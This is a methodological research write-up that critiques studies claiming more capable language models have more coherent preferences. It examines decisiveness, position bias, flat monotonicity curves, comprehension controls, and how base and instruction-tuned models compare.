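A model can improve on most coherence tests just by giving the same answer more often when researchers repeat a question, without ranking the outcomes any better. Mazeika and colleagues and *AI Revealed Preferences* both found that more capable models had fewer cycles and were also more decisive, so greater decisiveness could explain some of the fall in cycles.

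### The same ranking with fewer cycles

Suppose a model ranks the apartment above the horse and the horse above the kayak, and picks the better option with probability $p$ in all three pairs. With one answer per pair, a cycle needs either two right answers and one wrong one, or two wrong and one right. For each of these, only one arrangement goes round in a circle, so the cycle probability is

$$p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p=p(1-p).$$

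A model would behave like this if it followed its ranking in some answers and picked at random in the rest. The table also gives its output entropy, which measures how much the answers vary when a question is repeated. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 bit if the two answers are equally common.

| $p$ | Answers picked at random | Output entropy | Cycles, one answer per pair | Cycles, true majorities |
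|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.97 bits | 24% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.47 bits | 9% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.08 bits | 1% | 0% |

The ranking is identical in all three rows, but the cycle probability falls from 24% to 1% because the model follows that ranking more reliably.

Utility-model fit improves in the same way. Suppose a researcher asks about each pair 20 times and a fitted utility function ranks the options correctly. At $p=0.6$, the majority of the 20 answers matches the ranking for 76% of pairs, and another 12% are tied. At $p=0.9$, the majority matches for practically every pair.

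Decisiveness alone can't produce a low cycle probability, though. If a model's majority choices followed no ranking, as if each were set by a coin flip, a quarter of its sets of three would be circular. Making the model more decisive would produce more cycles in those sets and fewer in the others. The two effects would cancel exactly, so the cycle probability would be 25% for every value of $p$. A model with few cycles therefore has some ranking, but a model with more cycles might have an equally good one and follow it less reliably.

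### What makes answers vary less

Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to reduce output entropy. A model with $p=0.6$ at temperature 1 would have $p=0.9$ at a temperature of about 0.18, and its cycle probability would fall from 24% to 9%. The two studies that found a trend ran their models at temperature 1, so differences in temperature don't explain their results.

However, training can widen the gaps between logits, as it did in Buchanan and Foster's copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Among the released models they tested, Gemma 4 31B's logit scale was more than 30 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, so a given difference in value between two portfolios changed its answers far more. Developers could cause such differences during post-training, intentionally or not.

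How to measure the variation in a model's answers also depends on the answer format. When a model may reply only with a letter, the gap between two logits determines how much its answers vary. A model that reasons first may reach different conclusions on different runs, but be almost certain of the letter each time it finishes reasoning. The entropy of the letter given the reasoning is then close to zero even if the answers vary a lot between runs, so researchers have to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning, to see the variation.

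Forcing a model to choose when it would otherwise refuse can also add noise to its answers. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random. If some models do this more than others, they will look less coherent on the hard questions even where they have no conflicting preferences.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

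A model that always answers "A" has an output entropy of zero for each prompt. When researchers pool its answers across both orders of the options, it appears to choose each option half the time. The rise in confidence that Mazeika and colleagues report therefore mixes two changes. More capable models may vary less when the same prompt is repeated, and they choose by position less often. Mazeika and colleagues themselves say that order effects become rare in larger models.

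In a small random sample of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The study's main evidence that such answers express indifference is that utility functions fit better after pooling.

Pooling answers across both orders of the options should improve the fit whether a model is indifferent between the options or ignores them. If a model ignores both options and answers "A", an unpooled answer counts as a preference for whichever option the researcher listed first. Pooling replaces that false preference with an even split. The better fit shows that these answers contain little information about the ranking, but it doesn't show why the model gave them.

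Buchanan and Foster's results seem to support the indifference reading, since their open models chose by position mostly when two portfolios had nearly equal value. But a constant bias toward one position would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's logit for "A", the first option, is always 1 higher than its preferences warrant. If it favours the apartment over the kayak by 3, it picks the apartment in either position, but if it favours the apartment by only 0.5, it picks whichever comes first, even though it isn't indifferent.

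Asking about more closely spaced amounts could help distinguish exact indifference from a bias or a preferential gap. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. If it prefers more money to less, it can be exactly indifferent between the car and only one amount. Answering "A" in both orders at both $2,500 and $3,500 would therefore point to a bias or a preferential gap. The published example goes from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, and these amounts are too far apart to show this.

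The direction of the bias can also change with the task, even within one model. *AI Revealed Preferences* measures position bias in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 200-point advantage means winning about 76% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing between Quora questions and the first by 196 points when choosing between work assignments. So if models express indifference by favouring a position, which position they favour can depend on the task.

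Averaging the two orders also hides the result in each order. Suppose a model's logits favour the apartment by 3 when the apartment is listed first, and the kayak by 1 when the kayak is listed first. At temperature 1, the model picks the apartment 95% of the time in the first order and 27% in the second, for an average of 61%. At temperature 0, these rates become 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, so lowering the temperature removes the preference from the average. Reporting the two orders separately would show this, along with any cycles that occur within one order but disappear in the average.

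### Leaving out the most biased models

*AI Revealed Preferences* asks about each pair once, in random order, so position bias adds to its cycle count. If a model's scores for three questions were spaced 200 Elo points apart, the cycle probability would be 10% without position bias. With the same scores and a bias of 483 points, as Llama 3.3 70B had on the Quora questions, it would be 23%, close to the 25% for random answers.

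To check how much this matters, the researchers recalculated the correlations without any model whose bias was 200 points or more.

| Cycles against the Intelligence Index | Models left | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| Quora, without strongly biased models | 14 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| GDPval, without strongly biased models | 13 | −0.25 | −0.22 |

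The Quora trend holds up fairly well, though its rank correlation is no longer statistically significant ($p=0.13$). The GDPval trend mostly disappears, and *AI Revealed Preferences* acknowledges that weak models with a strong bias and many cycles may have inflated it.

But besides removing position bias, the filter changes the mix of models. Five of the seven models it drops from the GDPval test are among the eight with the lowest Intelligence Index scores, so the remaining models span a narrower range of capability, which makes a trend harder to detect. Six of those seven, and all six that it drops from the Quora test, answer without reasoning first. With only 13 models left, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the filtered data can't distinguish a strong trend from none.

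The researchers still prefer the unfiltered results, arguing that circular choices are incoherent whether position bias or an inconsistent utility function causes them. That is reasonable for judging how predictable a model will be in use, because a user sees the options in one order and gets one answer. It is less convincing for judging whether the model's values are better ordered, since reducing position bias would lower the number of cycles without changing the ranking.

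Mazeika and colleagues would not call choosing by position incoherent, since they read it as a tie. But a cycle count based on single answers would still penalise the model. If it were indifferent between all three options and chose by position, with the order in each pair randomised, its answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time even though its preferences were consistent.

### Flat curves that count as coherent

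Strict monotonicity has a similar weakness, because a flat series of win rates passes. The weakness remains even though *Incoherent Values?* ran its forced choices at temperature 0, which removed most of the variation between repeats.

This could matter a lot. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict monotonicity of all 16 configurations, but its average win-rate curve was nearly flat.

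| Configuration | Strictly monotonic series | Series with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |

The two Opus configurations have the lowest shares of significant upward trends in the study. With reasoning on, at least 22% of Opus's 3,000 series (more than 660) must have passed the strict monotonicity test without a significant upward trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scores far below Opus on strict monotonicity but far above it on the trend test. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5.

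A flat series can be the right result. If the fixed statement describes a catastrophe, a model should prefer all seven versions of a medical treatment to it, so the win rate should be 1 throughout. A series that stays at 0.5 because the model always answers "A" is much weaker evidence of coherent preferences.

Most of Opus's flat series are probably reasonable. With reasoning on, its held-out choices were highly predictable from the version and the fixed statement (an AUC of 96.1%), which would be unlikely if many of its win rates stayed at 0.5. Opus seems to have strong preferences between subjects that outweigh the differences between versions of one outcome. This is consistent, but if Opus would decide a comparison the same way for all seven versions, that comparison can't show whether it values them in the right order.

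Researchers could fix this by reporting how many series are flat, at what level, and what share of the rest never fall. They could also choose fixed statements that each model values more than the weakest version on the ladder and less than the strongest. A coherent model would then have to change its answer somewhere along the ladder.

### Separating a better ranking from firmer answers

Researchers can control for decisiveness by comparing models at the same output entropy. With access to the logits, they can adjust each model's temperature until the average entropies match, then count cycles again. Raising the temperature to about 5.4 would bring the model with $p=0.9$ down to $p=0.6$ and remove its advantage in cycles. If a stronger model still had fewer cycles after matching, its choices would be better ordered as well as more decisive.

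However, matching models on decisiveness can remove part of a real improvement in coherence. A model may be more decisive because it distinguishes the outcomes more clearly, and that could be part of what makes its preferences coherent. Matching is also hard to apply to reasoning models. It is therefore best to report the matched result next to the original one.

Counting cycles among majority choices avoids changing the temperature, but it takes many answers when preferences are weak. At $p=0.6$, majorities of 20 answers, with ties broken at random, would still form cycles 15% of the time. Reducing this to 1% would take about 130 answers per pair. *AI Revealed Preferences* has only one answer per pair, which is too few to estimate majorities.

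At temperature 0, a model that answers without reasoning gives its majority choice for a prompt in a single answer. Under these conditions, the GPT-5.4 models in *Incoherent Values?* still ranged from 25.3% to 54.1% on strict monotonicity. Random variation between repeats is therefore a poor explanation for these differences, although wording and position could still matter.

Chawla and colleagues use a random-utility null, which estimates how much inconsistency to expect from a model that has a single ranking but answers as noisily as the model being tested. They calculate each item's average win rate, then fit a curve that predicts the result of any pair from the difference between the two averages. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. They use it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and check whether the real answers violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than the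 simulated ones do. Because the simulated answers are about as hesitant as the real ones, a model isn't penalised just for being hesitant.

They repeated this within each of eight combinations of wording and order, and found excess violations every time. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest of the seven models, had the largest typical excess on all four tasks. Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess than the older Gemma 3 12B on all four (0.033 against 0.086 on moral dilemmas, for example). But Qwen 3.6 35B had a larger excess than Qwen 2.5 14B on moral dilemmas (0.086 against 0.039), though its excess was smaller on jokes and city populations. This is some evidence that larger models' choices are better ordered after allowing for noise, but it comes from seven models that differ in much more than size. The null also assumes that choices are equally noisy for every item, and a more decisive model can have larger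 violations when it has any.

The result also depends on the shape of the null. Under a Bradley–Terry model, picking the apartment over the horse and the horse over the kayak 60% of the time each implies a cycle probability of 22%, close to the 24% in the earlier example. At 90%, it implies only 2%, compared with 9% in the example, so the firmer model looks less coherent by this test. Both examples fit the more flexible null, which allows any curve that never falls, including one that jumps to 0.6 or 0.9 and stays there.

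These controls don't show whether a model that picks "A" would rather not choose. Researchers can test this by adding a neutral option, such as "no preference", and asking again in both orders. If GPT-4o chose the neutral option when comparing $3,000 with the car, that would support the indifference reading. If it kept answering "A", position bias would be more likely. The extra-dollar test could then help separate indifference from a preferential gap.

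If researchers leave out neutral answers, a model's score can rise with no change in its ranking. Suppose a model's answers agree with its ranking 95% of the time on 60 clear pairs and 55% of the time on 40 close ones. Its average under forced choice is 79%. If it marks all the close pairs as neutral and the researchers exclude them, its score rises to 95%. Chawla and colleagues dropped the "neither funnier" answers from their human data on jokes. To compare models, researchers would need to report how often each one chose the neutral option and compare them on the same pairs. They would also need to check whether a neutral answer reflects indifference, since a model trained to appear impartial might say "no preference" about two groups of people and still favour one of them when it has to choose.

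## Checking whether comprehension and general capability explain the trend

A model can also fail a coherence test because it misunderstands the questions. Suppose a weak model has a firm ranking of the apartment, the horse and the kayak, but mixes up the labels in a tenth of its answers. Its cycle probability would be 9%, the same as if its preferences flipped that often. If stronger models mix up labels less often, they will have fewer cycles even if their preferences are no more coherent.

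Misunderstandings cause cycles only if they vary from question to question. A model that always took "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" as bad news would rank it low every time, and its choices would still be consistent. But a consistent misunderstanding can make a model fail lottery and ladder tests, because the researcher decides beforehand how the options relate to each other. A model that always mistook a ladder's fifth version for something worse than the fourth would fail, even if its preferences were coherent given what it thought the sentences meant.

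### What a model needs to be able to do

The scores require different skills, so weak models have more ways to fail some tests than others.

| Score | Skill required | Mistake that looks like incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Matching each option to its letter | Answering "B" for the option labelled "A" |
| Cycle probability and utility-model fit | Reading an outcome the same way in every pair | Taking a fall in poverty as good news in one pair and bad news in another |
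| Strict monotonicity | Noticing small improvements without seeing the versions side by side | Missing that version 5 is better than version 4 |
| Error on explicit lotteries | Weighing prizes by their stated chances | Treating a 30% chance like a coin toss |
| Error on implicit lotteries | Knowing what could happen and how likely it is | Not knowing who might run for president |
| Error in valuing means to an end | Knowing which events make others likely | Not knowing that hard work helps people get promoted |

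Lotteries require the most comprehension. If a prize has utility 3 and nothing has utility 0, a 30% chance of the prize should have utility 0.9. A model that treats the 30% chance as a coin toss gives it 1.5, an error of 0.6. An error of that size is well within the range that Mazeika and colleagues plotted, so misunderstanding percentages could account for a weak model's whole score.

Misunderstanding is an even more likely explanation when the model has to supply the probabilities. Suppose it assigns the same probability to Bob's promotion whether or not he works hard. If its preferences depend only on the results, it should then value working hard and not working hard equally. The researchers would count this as an error because their own probabilities are 70% and 20%. Their control with unrealistic probabilities doesn't rule out this explanation, because it doesn't show what probabilities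 a weak model would assign to Bob's promotion.

In Mazeika and colleagues' results, the correlation with MMLU is strongest for explicit lotteries, weaker for implicit ones and weakest for means to an end. If comprehension were the whole explanation, we might expect the tests that require the most knowledge to show the strongest trends, but they don't. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a test with only 20 scenarios gives noisy scores, and noise weakens a correlation.

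### Answering a forced choice is a skill

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary demand" for a skill that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. Such demands can hide what a small model is able to do.

The forced-choice format makes such a demand. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared it with string probability, which checks which of two sentences a model assigns the higher probability, without asking it a question. Small models did poorly when they had to answer a prompt, but larger ones did better. With the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice gave much better results than string probability. The study suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities, loosely like producing and understanding language, and doesn't conclude that either reveals a model's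 true ability.

The format probably matters most for the smallest models in Mazeika and colleagues' sample, such as Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It is less of a problem for recent small models. In *Incoherent Values?*, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral picked the better of two versions 90.8% of the time, which required matching most options to their letters.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) used forced choices to test one aspect of comprehension, whether models recognise when a word for a container refers to its contents, as "bottle" does in "he drank the whole bottle".

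| Model | Familiar containers | Novel containers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74% | 53% |

People scored 94% on the novel containers. The two small models scored 82% and 74% on familiar containers, so they could handle the format, but they scored near chance on novel ones. A control question therefore has to be as hard to understand as the preference question it accompanies. Asking whether $500,000 is more than $10 would show only that the model can answer with the option letters.

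### Control questions, paraphrases and missing answers

The most direct control keeps the options and labels but asks a question with a known answer. After asking which of two gambles a model prefers, a researcher can ask which pays more on average. If the model gets this wrong, its errors on lotteries may be weak evidence about its preferences. If it gets this right and its choices still violate expected utility, misunderstanding the percentages is an unlikely explanation. For implicit lotteries, the researcher can ask the model for its own probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues did with diseases.

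The control also gives a baseline for cycles. If a model gets 90% of the known-answer questions right and its mistakes are random, it would produce cycles 9% of the time even with a firm ranking. A measured rate of 9% would therefore be no evidence of incoherent preferences, though a higher rate, such as 15%, would need further explanation.

All 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's study passed its easiest test, which is a partial control for comprehension. The models could evidently read the numbers and treated a higher return and a lower risk as better. Misreading is therefore a less likely reason for their failures on the harder tests, though those tests also require weighing return against risk.

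Paraphrases are another check on comprehension, since a model that understands an outcome should treat two descriptions of it the same way. But preferences can also change when there is nothing to misunderstand. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices with no clear winner, such as what to name a child. Models often had strong and reproducible preferences, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically.

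Translation can have a similar effect. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in Korean and English, 40 times each. Changing the language shifted the probability of a given choice by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six choices per model. Choices were generally more extreme in English. Translation made much less difference in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, but their list ranges from coffee mugs to asteroid impacts, which makes it easier to rank consistently than a set of dilemmas.

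A failed paraphrase check is therefore ambiguous. Researchers can partly resolve this by paraphrasing the known-answer questions in the same way. If a model's factual answers stay the same while its preferences change, comprehension is probably not the problem.

Discarding replies with no usable answer can also create violations. *Incoherent Values?* excludes them from its win rates and doesn't report how many there were. Suppose a model always answers "A", so every version on a ladder has a pooled win rate of 0.5. If the model's replies are unusable whenever version 4 comes second, only the answers with version 4 first remain, and that version's win rate jumps to 1. The return to 0.5 at version 5 then looks like a violation.

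Missing replies could matter particularly for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning on, because the researchers capped their output at 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning configurations. A reply that reached the cap before giving its final letter would have been missing from the data.

### What within-ladder accuracy rules out

*Incoherent Values?* has the best comprehension control of the main studies, because it also had models compare the versions of each outcome directly. Each model answered 42 of these questions per ladder, or 4,200 in total. Its within-ladder accuracy is the share of questions on which it picked the better version.

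| Model, reasoning off | Within-ladder accuracy | Ladders ordered perfectly | Strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 70 of 100 | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3B | 90.8% | 12 of 100 | 58.2% |

GPT-5.4 made about 42 mistakes in 4,200 direct comparisons but failed about 1,760 of its 3,000 monotonicity tests. Even if it failed every test on the 30 ladders where it made a mistake, that would account for only 900 failures. The other 860 or so must come from the 70 ladders it ordered perfectly, so it failed at least 41% of the tests on those ladders, and misunderstanding the steps doesn't explain these failures.

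By the same calculation, all of Ministral's failures could be on ladders it didn't fully understand. It failed about 1,250 tests, and the 88 ladders on which it made at least one mistake account for 2,640 tests.

The overall accuracy also understates how hard the steps are, because only six of the 21 pairs on a ladder are neighbours and the rest are further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. If all of Ministral's mistakes were between neighbours, it would have got 32% of the questions about neighbours wrong. GPT-5.4 would have got 3.5% wrong, still far below the roughly 14% of steps where its win rate would have to drop to produce its monotonicity score.

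Across the 15 configurations with both scores, the correlation between within-ladder accuracy and strict monotonicity is about 0.15, so differences in how well models understand the ladders explain little of the variation in monotonicity. However, nearly all the accuracies are above 94%, and a correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range.

This control does not rule out that a model recognises version 5 as better than version 4 when it sees both, but misses the difference when it sees only one next to a statement about poverty. Ajayi and colleagues admit that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for models to distinguish. They still regard the failures as incoherence, because the model's choices between versions and outside statements contradict its own direct comparisons. That seems right for GPT-5.4. A fairer comparison with Ministral would score each model only on ladders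 that both ordered perfectly, or would score each against the order it gave instead of the intended one.

### Should researchers adjust for capability?

Removing the effect of mixed-up labels is uncontroversial, but it is less clear whether researchers should also remove the effect of general capability, because capability might be what makes preferences coherent.

The case for adjusting for general capability has a precedent in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. Six of its 12 researchers, including Mazeika, later worked on *Utility Engineering*. The paper put 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale. Its capability score was the first principal component of these results, the weighted sum that varied most between models, which captured 70.8% of the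 variation. The paper then calculated the score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation was hardly distinct from them. The correlation was 0.822 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.812 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warn of the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two measures capture different things because they have different names.

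By this standard, several coherence scores look like capability scores. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations with MMLU above 0.75 in absolute value for confidence, cycles and fit, and *AI Revealed Preferences* reports one of 0.67 for Quora cycles. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, and all of these are well above that, though they aren't exactly comparable with the rank correlations in *Safetywashing*.

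They also show how a score can mix two properties. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether it was right. It is often used to measure calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But their Brier scores are

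$$0.9\times0.1=0.09\quad\text{and}\quad0.6\times0.4=0.24.$$

A less accurate model can get a worse Brier score even when its calibration is just as good. Ren and colleagues reversed Brier scores so that higher was better, and found that on MMLU they had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.201 with accuracy.

Cycle probability has the same problem, because it also falls when a model follows an unchanged ranking more reliably. Ren and colleagues recommend building the control into a score rather than relying on researchers to adjust afterwards, because they found that later work on image recognition had moved away from adjusted metrics. A coherence score could count a drop on a ladder only when the model prefers the higher version in a direct comparison of the two.

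The case against adjusting for comprehension is that understanding outcomes is part of having coherent preferences about them. A model can't have a stable view on a carbon tax if it doesn't know what one does. Mazeika and colleagues describe expected utility as combining an agent's values with its model of the world, so a better model of the world should improve coherence. On this view, capability makes preferences more coherent by improving understanding, and adjusting for that understanding would remove the effect the researchers want to measure. *AI Revealed Preferences* gives a similar reason for not removing the effect of position bias.

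A high correlation with capability can also be a finding in its own right. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues report that more capable models know more about making weapons, with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value, and they treat this as a growing risk rather than a flaw in the test. Mazeika and colleagues likewise present coherence as a concern, so they can accept the argument of *Safetywashing* and still report that coherence rises with capability.

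Whether to adjust the trend for comprehension depends on the claim. The unadjusted trend is the right one for predicting whether the next model will make consistent choices, because users will benefit from any improvement in comprehension too. Claiming that stronger models have better-ordered values requires showing that weak models understood the questions. Adjusting for the capability index itself makes no sense in either case, because that would leave no variation in capability to produce a trend. It is better to adjust for a specific skill, such as accuracy on questions that have known answers and use the same options.

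Comparing models with similar capability scores answers a separate question, whether coherence scores add information beyond capability. Strict monotonicity may add some, since GPT-5.4 scores lower on it than much weaker models do. But Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, and a weakness of strict monotonicity is that flat curves pass.

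## Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

To find out at what stage of training a model's preferences become coherent, which controls for comprehension don't show, researchers can compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model its developer made from it. The two have the same size and pretraining, so any difference in coherence must come from post-training or from how researchers questioned them.

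Most studies of the trend, including *Utility Engineering* and *AI Revealed Preferences*, test only post-trained models, so they can't compare them with base models. Chawla and colleagues chose seven models from several families, with different sizes and styles of post-training, but all were instruction-tuned or reasoning models.

### Getting a choice from a base model

A base model may not answer a forced-choice prompt, so researchers usually use log-probability scoring. They take the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token and divide each by their sum. If "A" has a probability of 0.03 and "B" has 0.02, they count the model as choosing A 60% of the time, although it would write something else 95% of the time.

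The method produces a number even when the model isn't choosing between the options. One remedy is to teach the model the answer format first. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) always began by training their base models on example answers, to teach them to put an option number where the answer belongs.

A worked example in the prompt can also teach the format. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, gave their base models the question "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes", and shuffled the options. They excluded several small models that still couldn't answer multiple-choice questions. An example like this shouldn't favour any outcome, but it means the base and instruction-tuned models get different prompts.

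### The GLM-4.5 pair

*Incoherent Values?* tested two versions of GLM-4.5, an open model from Z.ai. One is the base checkpoint, saved after pretraining. The other is the finished hybrid model, whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

| Score | Base | Hybrid, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Series with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
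| Held-out AUC | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Held-out AUC, places on the ladder shuffled | 59.2% | 69.8% |

Post-training seems to have made the model far more coherent when measured by strict monotonicity, but to have made little difference by the measures in the next two rows. The base model clearly responded to improvements. In at least 77% of its series, the win rate rose significantly overall but fell at some point.

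The most likely reason is that the researchers scored the two models differently. They used log-probabilities for the base model, but for the hybrid they recorded only the letter it wrote at temperature 0, which hides small changes in probability. The table shows a hypothetical base model comparing seven versions of a medical treatment with a fall in poverty.

| Version of the treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
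|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking it, listed first | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Probability of picking it, listed second | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| **Win rate from log-probabilities** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| **Win rate from letters at temperature 0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

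With log-probabilities, the win rate drops by 0.01 at version 4, so the series fails even though its isotonic R² is above 0.99. With letters, the model always picks the first option, so its win rate stays at 0.5 and the flat series passes. Random answers also pass at different rates under the two methods. About 3% of random series pass when each win rate comes from two letters, while the chance that seven random probabilities fall in rising order is 1 in 5,040.

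Ajayi and colleagues don't discuss this explanation or say how they turned log-probabilities into the answer counts that their trend test needs. If they simulated 20 answers from each probability, random variation would have added more drops.

The trend test, which counts only upward trends, found them in 87.4% of the base model's series. This counts against the suggestion in the paper's appendix that the base model had a strong trend in the wrong direction. Isotonic R² alone could not rule out that explanation, because it accepts falling series as well as rising ones.

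The paper uses the base model as an example of how choices can be predictable without being strictly ordered. That contrast depends too much on the scoring for readers to conclude much about base models. The researchers could resolve this by scoring the hybrid with log-probabilities too, since it is an open model. They would also need the base model's within-ladder accuracy, which they couldn't measure because they had no suitable hardware.

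### A study that found base models more consistent

Moore and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. They asked four or five yes-or-no questions about each of several hundred topics and measured how much a model's probabilities of supporting and opposing the topic changed from question to question. A score of 0 means no change, and about 0.46 means a complete reversal of position.

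| Inconsistency within a topic | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Most consistent topic | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Least consistent topic | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

These scores are for US topics, with questions in English. The scores for people are probably too high, because people could answer only yes or no, whereas the models' scores were based on probabilities.

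The effect of instruction tuning on Llama 3's consistency varied by topic. The tuned model was more consistent than the base model on women's rights (an inconsistency score of 0, compared with about 0.1) but less consistent on euthanasia (about 0.4, compared with about 0.2). Moore and colleagues also report that base models were generally more consistent across paraphrases, but they contradict themselves about Llama 3. They name it as the exception in a figure caption, but write in the text that the tuned version was 33% less consistent than the base.

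The measure favours models that don't lean strongly either way. A model whose support for euthanasia moves between 45% and 55% scores close to 0, while one that moves between 0% and 100% gets the maximum. Moore and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model that is evenly split every time from one that gives confident but contradictory answers, which is reasonable in a study of contradictions. But a base model with no views could score a perfect 0. Log-probability scoring helps base models here, where small changes barely count, but hurts them in the ladder test, where any drop is a failure.

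Different answers within a topic can also be coherent. Someone may think that euthanasia should be legal and agree that people could misuse it, but the study counts the first answer as support and the second as opposition. A tuned model that distinguishes between these questions could look less consistent than a base model that doesn't. The results fit the idea that post-training makes answers more extreme, but they are weak evidence that it makes preferences less coherent.

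### Utility-model fit before and after instruction tuning

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, ran a test closer to those in the main studies. They asked language models to choose between two lotteries, such as one with an even chance of $100 or $200 and another with a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. They fitted many kinds of utility model to each language model's choices, including some that depart from expected utility, and used the best one to predict held-out choices.

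| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.9% | 82.7% |

Instruction tuning improved the fit in both pairs, by 24 and 8 percentage points. The same family of utility functions fitted best before and after tuning. We would expect this if tuning made an existing pattern clearer, but one family can describe very different attitudes to risk.

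Less random answers could explain much of the improvement. If a base model had perfectly coherent preferences but followed them in only 70% of its answers, its utility function would predict 70% of its choices, about the figure for the Llama base model. Wang and colleagues say that accuracy can't be expected to reach 100%, because their utility models treat choices as partly random. Using the probabilities each model assigns to the options, instead of single choices, would help show whether the base model's preferences were incoherent or only weakly expressed.

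Later training doesn't always improve the fit. DeepSeek's reasoning model built from the same Llama base scored 60.1%, below the base model itself.

A model whose choices fit a utility function better under one prompt can still have different preferences under another. Wang and colleagues gave the models a 13-question test of risk tolerance, with prompts that encouraged either caution or risk-taking. Changing the prompt moved the Llama base model's score by 10 points and the instruction-tuned model's by 27. The tuned model may follow one utility function closely when told to be cautious and a different one when told to take risks.

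### What the stages of post-training change

Several training stages often separate a base model from a finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question, then reinforces those that earn higher rewards than the others.

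Liu, Xu and colleagues controlled these stages by training three base models themselves (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% and compared SFT alone with four sequences that added DPO, GRPO or both.

The study shows that post-training can make a model more one-sided than its training data. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the models generally chose the Democratic side on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. This effect was stronger when training ended with SFT or DPO than when it ended with GRPO. The study measured whose answers a model gave, so it doesn't show whether any stage reduced cycles or improved utility-model fit.

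DPO also produced high confidence in the chosen answer, regardless of the mix of opinions in the training data. High confidence means low output entropy, which can reduce preference cycles without improving the ranking. A drop in cycles after DPO would therefore be weak evidence of better-ordered preferences unless researchers controlled for entropy.

The sequence of training stages affected amplification more than the choice among the three models did. Amplification was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and strong when it came after. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model's answers so uniform that GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from. If the same is true of decisiveness, two assistants trained with the same methods in a different order could differ in coherence.

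Training history also affected how easily answers changed. When the researchers tried to change Llama's answers without retraining it, models that had learned Republican answers in both training stages changed 2% of their answers, while models that had stayed balanced in both changed 58%. Resistance to such attempts may therefore reflect how one-sided a model's training was, and a researcher could mistake it for coherent preferences.

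### Training a model to be consistent

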